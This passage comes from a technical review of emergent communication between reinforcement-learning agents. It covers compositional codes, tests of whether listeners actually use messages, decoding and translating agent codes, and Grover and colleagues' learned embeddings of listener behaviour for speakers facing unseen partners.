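Mordatch and Abbeel's other explanation, that the agents were trained on many kinds of world at once, may therefore matter more. In a world with one landmark, the speaker needs only a symbol for the action, and in a world with one action, only a symbol for the landmark. The agents can then reuse these symbols in worlds where they need to convey both the action and the landmark.

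The second addition rewards agents for predicting each other's goals. At the end of an episode, each agent i outputs a guess ĝᵢⱼ about the goal gⱼ of every other agent j, and the agents receive

−Σ ‖ĝᵢⱼ − gⱼ‖², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The guesses don't affect the agents' movements, but they give the speaker a reason to send clear symbols even while its listener still moves badly. This helps with the deadlock at the start of training. Mordatch and Abbeel found the guesses useful in their more complex worlds.

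### Does composition arise without such pressure?

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argue in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that agents' signals usually don't come to resemble natural language. In their game, an answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. A questioner who can't see the object has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, but the answerer doesn't know which two. They exchange symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses.

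The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. A questioner that knows the code for "red" and the code for "square" should cope with a red square even if it has never met one. All three versions of the game led to 100% accuracy on the training objects, but the results on new objects were very different:

| Symbols available to questioner and answerer | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right | At least one right |
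| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 and 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 and 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. The 4,096 possible pairs were enough for it to use several for the same object, but the agents had no agreed pair for a new object.

Symbols had no stable meaning in the second version, even though it has exactly one answer symbol for each of the 12 attribute values, which looks ideal for a compositional code. The questioner used its first symbol to convey which two attributes it wanted, and the answerer replied with a pair of symbols that jointly identified both values. A symbol's meaning changed with the question and the round.

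Only the third version produced a compositional code. Without memory, the answerer can't tell the first round from the second, so its symbols have to mean the same in both. The questioner asked for one attribute at a time, and the answerer's symbol 1 meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after one about shape. The researchers removed the memory and reduced the vocabulary at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The test was also small, with about 13 new objects.

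The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because both attribute compositional language to pressures beyond the task reward. Mordatch and Abbeel name the vocabulary penalty and varied training as causes, and Kottur and colleagues got a compositional code once they added restrictions. The papers disagree about which pressures work. A tight limit on symbols helped in the question game but stalled training in ParticleWorld, and Mordatch and Abbeel's agents composed messages even though they had memory.

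Mordatch and Abbeel inferred composition from which symbols appeared in which situations. They tested the agents in unfamiliar worlds with different numbers and colours of agents and landmarks, but they report no test in which the agents had to understand a combination of action and landmark that training had left out. Kottur and colleagues tested composition more directly by withholding some objects from training. In the first two versions of their experiment, agents could score perfectly in training and still fail on the withheld objects.

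### Symbols as points in a space

In standard ParticleWorld, each symbol is a list of zeros with a single 1, so any two symbols are the same distance apart, √2. Human words aren't equally far apart, since "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "lorry". *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets agents learn where to place their symbols. The speaker still chooses from a fixed set, but each symbol is a point in a space with c dimensions, and training adjusts these points along with the rest of the model.

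They tested this with MADDPG in worlds based on ParticleWorld, with random noise added to the messages. One world has three landmarks in a triangle, and another has nine landmarks in three clusters. The landmarks stay in the same places, so a symbol can stand for a location. The table gives the median reward over five runs.

| World | Noise (σ) | Numbers per message (c) | Learned points | Standard symbols |
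| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle, equally likely targets | 0.9 | 9 | −124 | −201 |
| Triangle, one target rare (2%) | 0.9 | 9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine landmarks | 0 | 3 | −60 | −96 |
| Nine landmarks | 0 | 9 | −65 | −66 |
| Nine landmarks | 0.5 | 9 | −100 | −132 |

In the triangle, the speaker needs only three symbols but has nine dimensions to put them in. If each coordinate must lie between 0 and 1, three points can all be √6 (about 2.45) apart, compared with 1.41 for standard symbols, so noise is less likely to turn one into another. With nine landmarks and only three numbers per message, standard symbols are at a disadvantage because there are only three of them. When both types of message had nine symbols and no noise, they did equally well.

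The last row is the most relevant to meaning. The agents gave nearby landmarks nearby symbols, which left more space between the clusters. Noise still caused mistakes, but the listener usually ended up at a neighbouring landmark instead of a distant one.

In a third world, two landmarks appeared at random places and one agent had to tell the other where to go. The learned points had no advantage here (−113.6 against −111.8), and messages made of freely chosen numbers did best (−97.8). However, when the researchers sent a point halfway between two learned symbols, which the listener had never received in training, the listener often went halfway between the two corresponding places.

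Tucker and colleagues then tested communication with people, using an image game instead of ParticleWorld. A speaker sees a picture and a listener chooses between that picture and another, so a listener who guesses is right 50% of the time. The researchers trained agents on eight of ten types of object and used 100 labelled examples to align the agents' symbols with a language model's representations of English words. At test time they turned people's descriptions of the pictures into points in the same space and sent these to the listeners, which is not possible with standard symbols. The listeners chose correctly 70% of the time for familiar types of object, but only 56% for the two types they had never seen.

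In the other direction, people saw a map of the agents' ten symbols with eight of them labelled. When asked which of two pictures an unlabelled symbol referred to, they chose correctly 70% of the time (with a standard error of 5 points). One picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so people only had to notice which group the symbol was in. The reward had also encouraged such groups, because it penalized mistaking one animal for another less than mistaking an animal for a vehicle. The result shows that people can use the layout of a code, but not that they understand its individual symbols.

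### Which features of language emerge in foraging games?

In Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, all agents share one network, so each agent is in effect talking to a copy of itself. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained agents with separate networks, without a centralised critic or a differentiable world. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid, each sees only the squares around it, and each sends one of four symbols at every step. In one game, each agent can see the score of only one of two items, and both agents have to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. In a second game, they have to collect two items in the order they appeared.

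The researchers looked for five features of human language, and the conditions for each were different.

The first is interchangeability, which means an agent can understand its own messages. Pairs that trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in just 6.5%, because each had learned to speak one code and understand another. When training included episodes with a copy of itself, an agent succeeded in 96.8% of episodes with either kind of partner. Adding a third agent worked nearly as well, with success rates of 97.7% for different partners and 94.4% for copies. Each agent then has to be understood by two others, who also have to understand each other, which makes a private code much harder to maintain.

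The incompatible codes also demonstrate arbitrariness, the second feature: symbols get their meaning only from agreement between the agents.

The third is cultural transmission. The researchers arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each with its two neighbours. If the agents also trained with copies of themselves, they could still communicate with agents further round the ring, though success declined with distance. Without this self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never trained with more than those of its neighbours.

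The fourth, displacement, is the ability to refer to things that are no longer present. In the second game, agents can exchange messages only when they are next to each other, after the items have appeared. A simple classifier could use the messages to predict, better than chance, where and when an item had appeared.

The evidence for the fifth feature, compositionality, is the least clear. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues measured whether similar situations lead to similar messages by correlating the distances between situations with the distances between messages. Without self-play, the correlation rose as the population grew from two agents to six, then levelled off. With self-play, it rose until the population had 12 to 15 agents, but it was highest in populations of two. The researchers suspect that these pairs had overfitted to each other. A high correlation is also weaker evidence of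 compositionality than success on withheld combinations, because a code can give similar situations similar messages without having separable parts.

As in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, some information passed between agents without symbols. In episodes where both items had high scores, agents that could send messages but not see each other succeeded 85% of the time. Without messages, they succeeded 60% of the time if they could see each other and 40% if they couldn't.

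### Signalling without listening

The classifier in the foraging games shows that the messages contain information about the items. This is positive signalling, and it doesn't establish that the other agent uses the information. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a case in which agents signal clearly and nobody listens. (Ryan Lowe was also the lead author of the MADDPG paper.)

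Their agents play a game with random payoffs. In each round, both agents see a new table showing what each would earn for every combination of actions. They exchange messages and then act at the same time. After training, an agent's message predicted its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. The researchers measured this as the mutual information between message and action, here in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits). They then repeated the training under other conditions:

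| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| A random symbol replaces every message before it arrives | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| The message output stays untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The correlation between an agent's actions and the messages it produced hardly changed when the other agent received random symbols instead, even though no information could then get through. The correlation arose because the same internal layers feed both the action and the message. These layers learn to separate situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tends to produce different symbols for different actions. The correlation almost disappeared when separate networks produced the actions and the messages.

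The speaker in the speaker-listener task can't move, so this mechanism doesn't apply there. It could arise in Simple Reference if an agent uses one network for both moving and speaking.

A small example shows the listener's side of such a failure in ParticleWorld. Suppose a speaker always sends symbol 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue, so its messages carry the full 1.58 bits about the target. The red landmark is at (0.9, 0), the green at (0, 0.6) and the blue at (0, −0.6). The listener starts at (0, 0), and the average of the three landmark positions is (0.3, 0), to its right. The table gives the probabilities that each of two listeners pushes right, up or down, with the remaining 0.10 split between pushing left and doing nothing.

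| Symbol received | Deaf listener (right, up, down) | Attentive listener (right, up, down) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (red) | 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 2 (green) | 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 |
| 3 (blue) | 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 |

The deaf listener heads for the midpoint whatever symbol it receives. When the target is red, its first push is the same as the attentive listener's, so someone watching only that step could conclude that it had understood. If we change only the symbol, from 1 to 2, the attentive listener turns upwards while the deaf one still goes right.

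### Changing the message

Lowe and colleagues turn this kind of intervention into a measure that they call the causal influence of communication. For one fixed situation with observation o, it is

Σₘ p(m) Σₐ π(a | o, m) log₂ [π(a | o, m) / p(a)],

where p(m) is how often the speaker would send message m and p(a) is the probability of action a averaged over those messages. If the three symbols are equally likely, the deaf listener scores 0 bits, because its probabilities never differ from their average. The attentive listener scores 0.87 bits. In the payoff games, the influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The messages were largely redundant there, since the payoff table was already a good guide to what the other agent would do.

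The measure treats each situation separately, which matters because a correlation taken over many episodes can mislead. In ParticleWorld, correlating symbols with the listener's pushes could miss a perfect listener. The red landmark is as likely to be on the listener's left as on its right, so over many random layouts symbol 1 precedes pushes in every direction equally often, and the correlation is zero. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example for their payoff games. A correlation can also appear without any listening if both agents observe something that affects both the message and the action.

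Another test, switching the channel off after training, can mislead because a network that has never received an empty message may fail even if the messages were useless. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second set of agents without a channel from the start, and they regard a higher reward with the channel as a strong sign of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, are more cautious, because the channel's extra network capacity might help the agents learn even if they don't communicate.

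In the speaker-listener task, the reward can show whether the listener uses the messages. A listener that ignores them loses at least 4/9 per step on average, however much capacity it has. If a pair reliably loses less than that over many random layouts, the listener must be using the symbols. The same reasoning supports Mordatch and Abbeel's comparison, since their agents couldn't see each other and had no other way to learn a partner's goal. The reward doesn't show what any particular symbol means. To find that out, one still has to change the symbols and watch how the listener responds.

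Researchers now apply the same tests to language models that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replace each message with one that the sender produced for a different problem, which changes the content but keeps the form familiar. On a set of competition mathematics problems, messages about the right problem raised one small model's accuracy by 15.00 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from content specific to the problem. The test had only 60 problems, and the 95% interval for the 6.67-point difference runs from 0.42 to 12.50.

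*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a much clearer case of listening. On an artificial task, the right message raised accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message from another example raised it only to 9.3%. When the researchers changed the fact given to the sender, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples, and in 72.9% it chose the answer that matched the new fact. The second figure is better evidence about meaning, because a receiver could change its answer at random.

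### Decoding and translating an unknown code

Changing messages requires control over the agents, so an observer who can only watch has to infer the meanings from behaviour. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, study an observer who sees the messages and the listener's moves, but not the goal or the listener's starting position. The observer knows how the world works and assumes the agents act optimally.

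Suppose a listener on a five-by-five grid receives a message and moves right, right and up. An optimal listener makes no wasted moves, so the goal must be at least two columns to the right of its starting point and one row above it. Wherever the listener started, the goal must then be in the three rightmost columns and the top four rows, which leaves 12 of the 25 squares. If the listener later responds to the same message by moving left, left and down, the goal must also be in the three leftmost columns and the bottom four rows. Only three squares, all in the middle column, satisfy both conditions.

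Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to make such inferences. It identified the exact goal for 12 of the 25 messages, came within one square for another 12, and was two squares off for the last. The researchers had assigned one message to each square, so this wasn't an emergent code. They also gave the decoder the same policy that had generated the moves. If the agents had developed their own code, an observer would have to guess how they behave, and a speaker might use several symbols for one goal.

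Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, studied codes that agents had developed themselves. A sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and a receiver must pick the photograph from a set of candidates. The researchers then trained a translation system on the agents' messages and on English captions, without pairing captions with messages. Such systems work by finding structure that the two languages share.

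The researchers scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with reference texts, in this case captions of the photograph. Average scores ranged from 6.08 to 9.21, depending on how they chose the other candidates. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.071, so the system wasn't just producing plausible captions. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had fewer of them to learn from.

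These scores are still low. The translations often captured the main subject of a photograph but got details wrong, and one ended with "and a mouse" when the picture had no mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system pads its translations to the usual length of a caption. A separate measure of how well a text fits an image gave 0.18 to 0.19 for the translations, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for real captions.

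A translation of this kind describes what a message tends to occur with, so it is evidence of signalling. For future work, Levy and colleagues propose testing it against the listener by translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the listener still picks the right photograph.

They also compared codes from separate training runs of the same game. Photographs that were easy to translate from one code weren't reliably easy to translate from another, which suggests that each pair had developed its own code. A dictionary for one pair may therefore not help much with another.

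## How can a listener's behaviour be turned into a description that a speaker can use?

A speaker that meets an unfamiliar listener doesn't know which code the listener expects. The speaker needs a description that can be computed for any listener and that is similar for listeners that behave alike. Numbering the known listeners wouldn't help, because a new one has no number yet.

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goal. In one of the oldest methods, from 1951, a player counts how often the other player has chosen each action. These counts are little help in describing a listener in ParticleWorld, which pushes left or right depending on where the landmarks are. A useful description has to capture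 how the listener's pushes depend on the message and the layout. Grover and colleagues train a neural network to turn recorded episodes into such a description, called an embedding, which is a short list of numbers that summarises the listener's policy.

### From an episode to five numbers

The method treats each agent as a black box, using what the agent observed and did but not its network or reward. In this version of ParticleWorld, a message has seven places instead of three, so the listener observes 15 numbers at each step instead of 11. Another five numbers encode its action.

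The encoder f, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, turns each pair of observation and action into a vector of five numbers. The embedding of an episode with T steps is the average of these vectors:

z = (1/T) × [f(o₁, a₁) + f(o₂, a₂) + … + f(o_T, a_T)].

Averaging can work because each of the five numbers can record whether the listener did a particular thing at a given step. For example, the first number could be 1 when the listener receives a certain message and pushes towards the red landmark, and 0 otherwise. Its average would then be the share of steps in which this happened. No one chooses these features by hand, so the encoder has to learn features whose averages are useful.

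*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), from the same year, describes a similar encoder for agents in grid worlds. The encoder turns each past episode into a vector and adds the vectors up. Unlike an average, the sum can also convey how much evidence there is, because it grows with the number of episodes.

An agent's behaviour can give a better description of it than its network parameters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, compared the two on randomly generated players of small card games, using a linear predictor to estimate each player's winnings against a random opponent. With compressed parameters, the predictor did no better than guessing the average for all players. With embeddings learned from behaviour by the method of Grover and colleagues, the squared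 error was 72% lower in a three-card version of poker and 32% lower in a six-card version.

### Training by imitation

The encoder needs a training signal, and Grover and colleagues use two. The first comes from imitation. A second network receives an observation together with an embedding and predicts what the agent will do. Both networks train together to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ Σ log π(a | o, f(e₂)) ],

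where n is the number of agents, e₁ and e₂ are two different episodes of agent i, and the inner sum runs over the observation-action pairs in e₁. If the network gives every action in a 25-step episode a probability of 0.8, the inner sum is 25 × ln 0.8 = −5.6. If it guesses evenly among five actions, the sum is 25 × ln 0.2 = −40.2.

The embedding comes from a different episode so that it has to capture what carries over between episodes. If e₁ and e₂ were the same episode, the encoder could score well by storing details of that episode's layout.

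One prediction network serves all the agents. Suppose that one listener goes to the red landmark after a certain message and another goes to the green one. Without an embedding to tell them apart, the network can do no better than give each destination a probability of one half. Training a separate network for each listener would avoid this, but it would take more data and would not help with a new listener.

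### Training by identification

The other signal rewards the encoder for telling agents apart. Training draws a reference episode and a positive episode from one agent, and a negative episode from another agent. If dp is the distance from the reference embedding to the positive one and dn the distance to the negative one, the triplet loss is

(1 + exp(dn − dp))⁻².

| dn | dp | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
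| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |

Reducing the loss therefore pulls episodes of the same agent together and pushes episodes of different agents apart. This effect is strongest when the other agent's episode is slightly closer than the same agent's episode (by about 0.7). Triplets have little effect when they are already in the right order by a wide margin or are badly wrong.

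The formula comes from *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (Hoffer and Ailon, 2014), which applied it to images. Hoffer and Ailon treat each triplet as a choice of which of two samples belongs with the reference. They treat 1/(1 + exp(dn − dp)) as the probability of choosing wrongly, and squaring it worked better for them than taking the usual logarithm. Using comparisons also avoids having to decide how close two samples must be to count as similar. Hoffer and Ailon note that two people who look similar in a collection of random objects may not look similar in a collection of portraits.

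### Combining the two

The hybrid objective subtracts the triplet loss from the imitation score:

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ Σ log π(a | o, f(e*)) − λ Σⱼ E[d(e₊, e₋, e*)] ].

Here e₊, e₋ and e* are the positive, negative and reference episodes, d is the triplet loss, and j runs over all agents other than i. The imitation part predicts the actions in e₊ from the embedding of e*. Grover and colleagues chose the weight λ from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 by testing on held-out interactions.

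Even with the largest of these weights, the identification part is small. With 14 listeners in training and embeddings that don't yet separate them, it is about 0.5 × 13 × 0.25 = 1.6, while the imitation part is around −40. But each part's effect on the encoder depends on its gradient, so the identification part can have more effect than its size suggests.

### Who has met whom

The meaning of a good result on new episodes depends on which agents the encoder was trained on. Grover and colleagues therefore draw a graph with a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that have interacted. In weak generalisation, the test adds only new edges, which are interactions between familiar agents that were not previously paired. In strong generalisation, it also adds new nodes. The encoder receives a few episodes of an agent it was not trained on and must produce an embedding that is useful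 for that agent's other interactions.

The terms vary between papers. *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018), a short companion paper, uses "weak" for new episodes of a familiar pairing and "intermediate" for new pairings of familiar agents.

In the ParticleWorld graph, edges run only between speakers and listeners. Grover and colleagues made 28 speakers by blocking one or two of the seven places in each speaker's messages (7 ways to block one and 21 ways to block two). They then trained 28 listeners, each with two of these speakers. The graph has 56 of 784 possible edges, and the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes for each.

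For weak generalisation, they removed one edge from every listener, which left each listener with a single speaker in the encoder's training data. For strong generalisation, they trained the encoder on 14 listeners and set aside 7 for validation and 7 for testing.

### How well the embeddings separate listeners

To measure how well embeddings distinguish agents, Grover and colleagues use the intra-inter cluster ratio:

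ratio = (average distance between embeddings of the same agent) / (average distance between embeddings of different agents).

A ratio near 0 means each agent's episodes form a tight cluster, far from other agents' episodes. A ratio of 1 means two episodes of the same agent are as far apart as episodes of different agents.

The formula lowers the ratio slightly because it includes the distance from each embedding to itself, which is zero. An encoder that learned nothing about the agents would score 0.90 with 10 episodes per agent and 0.99 with 100, instead of 1. The effect should be negligible in ParticleWorld, where 1,000 episodes are available per pairing, but it would matter if someone repeated the test with only a few episodes.

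The researchers also tested the method on RoboSumo, in which simulated four-legged robots wrestle.

| Training objective | ParticleWorld, weak | ParticleWorld, strong | RoboSumo, weak | RoboSumo, strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Identification | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Hybrid | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

A rough model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose each listener's embeddings scatter around a centre of its own with standard deviation σ, and the centres scatter with standard deviation s. If both follow a normal distribution, the ratio is

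σ / √(σ² + s²),

and its square is the share of the variation that comes from differences between episodes of the same listener. At a ratio of 0.50 this share is 25%. At 0.85 it is 72%, so most of what distinguishes two embeddings has nothing to do with which listener produced them.

Suppose we have one episode from an unseen listener and want to know which of two other episodes is from the same listener. With five-number embeddings, picking the one with the closer embedding is right about 93% of the time at a ratio of 0.50, but only about 65% at 0.85. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The embedding of a single episode therefore contains some information about a new listener, but not enough to recognise it reliably.

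More episodes should help. If the scatter within a listener is random, averaging the embeddings of ten episodes would lower a ratio of 0.85 to about 0.45. Averaging wouldn't help if the encoder had never learned to represent the features that distinguish a new listener.

Strong generalisation is so much harder in ParticleWorld probably mainly because its episodes are shorter and less varied. The number of agents doesn't explain the difference, since the RoboSumo encoder trained on only 15 and its ratios hardly changed with new ones. A RoboSumo wrestling match can last 500 steps, while a ParticleWorld episode lasts 25 and has a single target. A speaker with a settled code sends much the same message throughout, so one episode mostly shows how the listener responds to one message out of three. Two episodes of the same listener have different targets two times out of three. When they do, the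 encoder has to infer, for example, how a listener will respond to the message for green from how it responded to the message for red. It can do this for a listener whose code it has met in training, but a new listener may combine responses in a way that no training listener did.

### Recognising the listener or the messages

Another problem with the ratio is that an encoder could separate listeners partly by the messages they receive, regardless of how they respond. A listener's observations include these messages, and each speaker has different places blocked. In the weak test, all of a listener's test episodes come from the one speaker that the researchers had held out, so the embeddings of those episodes could cluster together even if the listener ignored every message.

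*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of such embeddings. An encoder can identify a policy by the situations in which it appears or the actions it tends to choose, without capturing how the policy maps situations to actions. A speaker needs that mapping because it has to know what the listener would do if it received a different message.

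Their remedy is to drop the encoder and train a shared network that predicts actions from a situation and an embedding. They then freeze the network and adjust the embedding until the predictions fit the recorded actions. They tried this on a simulated hopping robot, using long recordings and testing the same policies in unfamiliar situations. A simple classifier identified the policy from the fitted embeddings every time, compared with 50% to 76% for three methods that encode the history. On chess games, however, the fitted embeddings identified 50% of players and the best encoder 70%.

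Giving several ParticleWorld listeners the same layouts and messages would directly test whether their embeddings reflect their behaviour. Any differences between the embeddings would then have to come from how the listeners respond.

### What averaging discards

An average is the same in whatever order the steps come. For a listener without memory this loses nothing that matters, because each push depends only on the current observation. The probability of its pushes, given what it observed, is

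π(a₁ | o₁) × π(a₂ | o₂) × … × π(a_T | o_T),

which doesn't depend on the order either. The listeners of Grover and colleagues have no memory, so the average suits them, although five numbers may still be too few to hold everything.

An average would not be enough to describe a listener that follows each message one step late. If the messages change at random, its push at each step is unrelated to the message it receives at that step. The average therefore makes it seem to ignore the messages, while the sequence shows that it follows every one. Grover and colleagues leave policies that depend on history to future work. In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue for encoding sequences because different policies can look identical in a single step.

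Wang and colleagues compared the averaging encoder with a Transformer, a type of network that can process an episode as a sequence. In one test, they used a linear classifier to identify which of 500 agents had played a game, where chance accuracy is 0.2%. In another, they used a linear predictor to estimate an agent's winnings against a random opponent. The table shows how much each embedding reduced the squared error of this estimate.

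| Game | Identified, averaging | Identified, Transformer | Error reduction, averaging | Error reduction, Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-card poker | 25.7% | 47.9% | 72.4% | 71.1% |
| Six-card poker | 38.9% | 57.8% | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Liar's dice | 76.6% | 89.5% | 67.2% | 56.6% |
| Noughts and crosses with hidden moves | 95.8% | 97.5% | 48.5% | 9.0% |

The Transformer was better at identifying agents, and the averaging encoder was better at predicting winnings. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the Transformer was also trained on a different objective, which only rewarded telling agents apart. Wang and colleagues attribute the averaging encoder's advantage to imitation, since an agent's winnings depend on its actions, and training it to imitate agents involves predicting those actions.

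### Knowing who the partner is and knowing what to do

Neither test shows that an agent can use an embedding to choose a better response. In liar's dice, Wang and colleagues also used similarities between embeddings to pick, from 450 agents, the one that should do best against a new opponent. The best possible choices would have earned an average of 0.538 per game, while always picking the agent with the best overall record earned 0.343. Choosing with the averaging embeddings did no better, and choosing with the Transformer's embeddings earned only 0.351. A trained policy might make better use of the same embeddings than this simple matching.

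Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested embeddings inside trained policies in ParticleWorld. They reversed the roles, so that a listener had to adapt to speakers with different codes, five in training and five new ones in the test. They also used a double version of the task in which both agents speak and listen. In the double version, embeddings from the method of Grover and colleagues contained 1.16 to 1.21 natural units of information about the partner's identity, out of a possible 1.61. Embeddings from the researchers' own encoder, which had the same access to the partner's behaviour, contained 0.81 to 0.86. Across their tasks, though, more information about identity didn't reliably go with higher reward, and agents using either encoder did poorly with unseen partners in both speaker-listener tasks.

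When Papoudakis and Albrecht added the triplet loss to their own encoder, reward rose in both tasks, with both familiar and new partners. So separating partners seems to help an agent adapt, but a description that separates them well can still leave out what the agent needs to know about a new partner.

### What the method requires

The encoder needs the listener's observations and actions. The speaker in the standard task observes neither, so the experimenters have to record the episodes, compute the embedding and add it to the speaker's input. Grover and colleagues therefore call the embedding privileged information.

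In a simulation these recordings are easy to obtain. Elsewhere they may not exist, as in Papoudakis and Albrecht's example of poker, where a player can't see the opponent's cards. Wallace and colleagues also consider access to such recordings often unrealistic, and both groups developed methods that need only the modelling agent's own observations after training.

Grover and colleagues call their method unsupervised because nobody has to label the behaviour, though the training data must still show which episodes belong to the same agent, since both objectives draw two episodes from one policy. That policy must also stay the same across episodes. If a listener changes its code between recordings, the imitation objective trains the encoder to predict the new code from the old one, and the triplet loss pulls the two episodes' embeddings together as if the code had not changed.

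## Does a speaker that knows its listener do better with listeners it has never met?

In principle, knowing the listener's code can triple a speaker's success rate. Suppose six listeners each use a different code for three landmarks, with one symbol per landmark. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such codes. The last column of the table shows how many targets a speaker gets right if it always sends symbol 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue.

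| Listener | Goes to after symbol 1 | After symbol 2 | After symbol 3 | Targets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Red | Green | Blue | 3 of 3 |
| B | Red | Blue | Green | 1 of 3 |
| C | Green | Red | Blue | 1 of 3 |
| D | Blue | Green | Red | 1 of 3 |
| E | Green | Blue | Red | 0 of 3 |
| F | Blue | Red | Green | 0 of 3 |

The fixed code is right in 6 of 18 cases, or one third, and no other fixed code does better on average. A speaker that knows which listener it has can send E symbol 3 for red, and it is right every time. If the speaker identifies its listener with probability q and otherwise uses a random code, it is right with probability

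q + (1 − q)/3.

One recorded episode can give a q as high as 0.5. For example, if the recording shows a listener going to the green landmark after symbol 1, the listener must be C or E. The speaker should then send symbol 1 for a green target but has to guess between symbols 2 and 3 for a red or blue one, so it is right with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Two recordings with randomly chosen symbols raise this to 8/9, because they identify the code unless both show the same symbol, which happens a third of the time.

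### The 2018 experiment

Grover and colleagues tested whether a speaker can use learned embeddings in this way. They started with the 28 listeners described earlier, each trained with two speakers whose messages had one or two of their seven places blocked. They then kept the listeners fixed and trained a new speaker to talk to them.

Training with all 28 listeners did not produce a useful new speaker under any method, with or without embeddings. The researchers therefore kept only the 14 listeners that had earned the most reward in their own training. They used six to train the speaker, four to choose the best version of it, and four for the final test.

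The plain speaker received only the target's colour, as three numbers. The other speakers also received a five-number embedding of the current listener. The researchers trained each type of speaker with MADDPG from five random starting points and ran 100 episodes with each test listener.

| Speaker | Reward with training listeners | Reward with test listeners | Drop | Test gain over plain speaker |
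| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | −11.66 | −18.99 | 7.33 | |
| With imitation embeddings | −11.68 | −17.75 | 6.07 | 1.24 |
| With identification embeddings | −11.68 | −17.68 | 6.00 | 1.31 |
| With hybrid embeddings | −11.77 | −17.20 | 5.43 | 1.79 |

All three kinds of embedding helped with new listeners. The largest gain, 1.79 points, was about a quarter of the 7.33 points the plain speaker lost when switching from familiar to new listeners. If the new listeners were as competent as the familiar ones, a speaker that could work out any listener's code from its embedding would have lost almost nothing, so the embeddings left most of the problem unsolved.

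### One code for six listeners

The training column shows that the plain speaker did as well as the informed ones with the six training listeners, and by a tiny margin it did best. If those listeners had needed different codes, the informed speakers should have done much better, as in the opening example, where an informed speaker is always right and a speaker with a fixed code is right a third of the time. The simplest explanation is that one code worked for all six.

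A speaker has some room to find such a code because it can choose symbols that suit its training listeners. Suppose there are seven possible messages and each listener assigns each message to a landmark at random. For red, the speaker can pick the message that the largest number of its six training listeners take to mean red. On average, that message works for 3.6 of the six, or 60%, but it works for a new listener only a third of the time. A fixed code can therefore do well in training and much worse with new listeners, even though the speaker hasn't changed.

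van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, describe a related weakness in agents that train together. Such agents can come to rely on their partners behaving in a particular way instead of reacting to what the partners do. In Grover and colleagues' experiment the listeners were fixed, so only the speaker could overfit.

A 60% success rate would still leave plenty of room for the embeddings to improve results in training, but they made no improvement. So the listeners' codes were probably more alike than random codes would be, which could be due to how the researchers made and chose the listeners.

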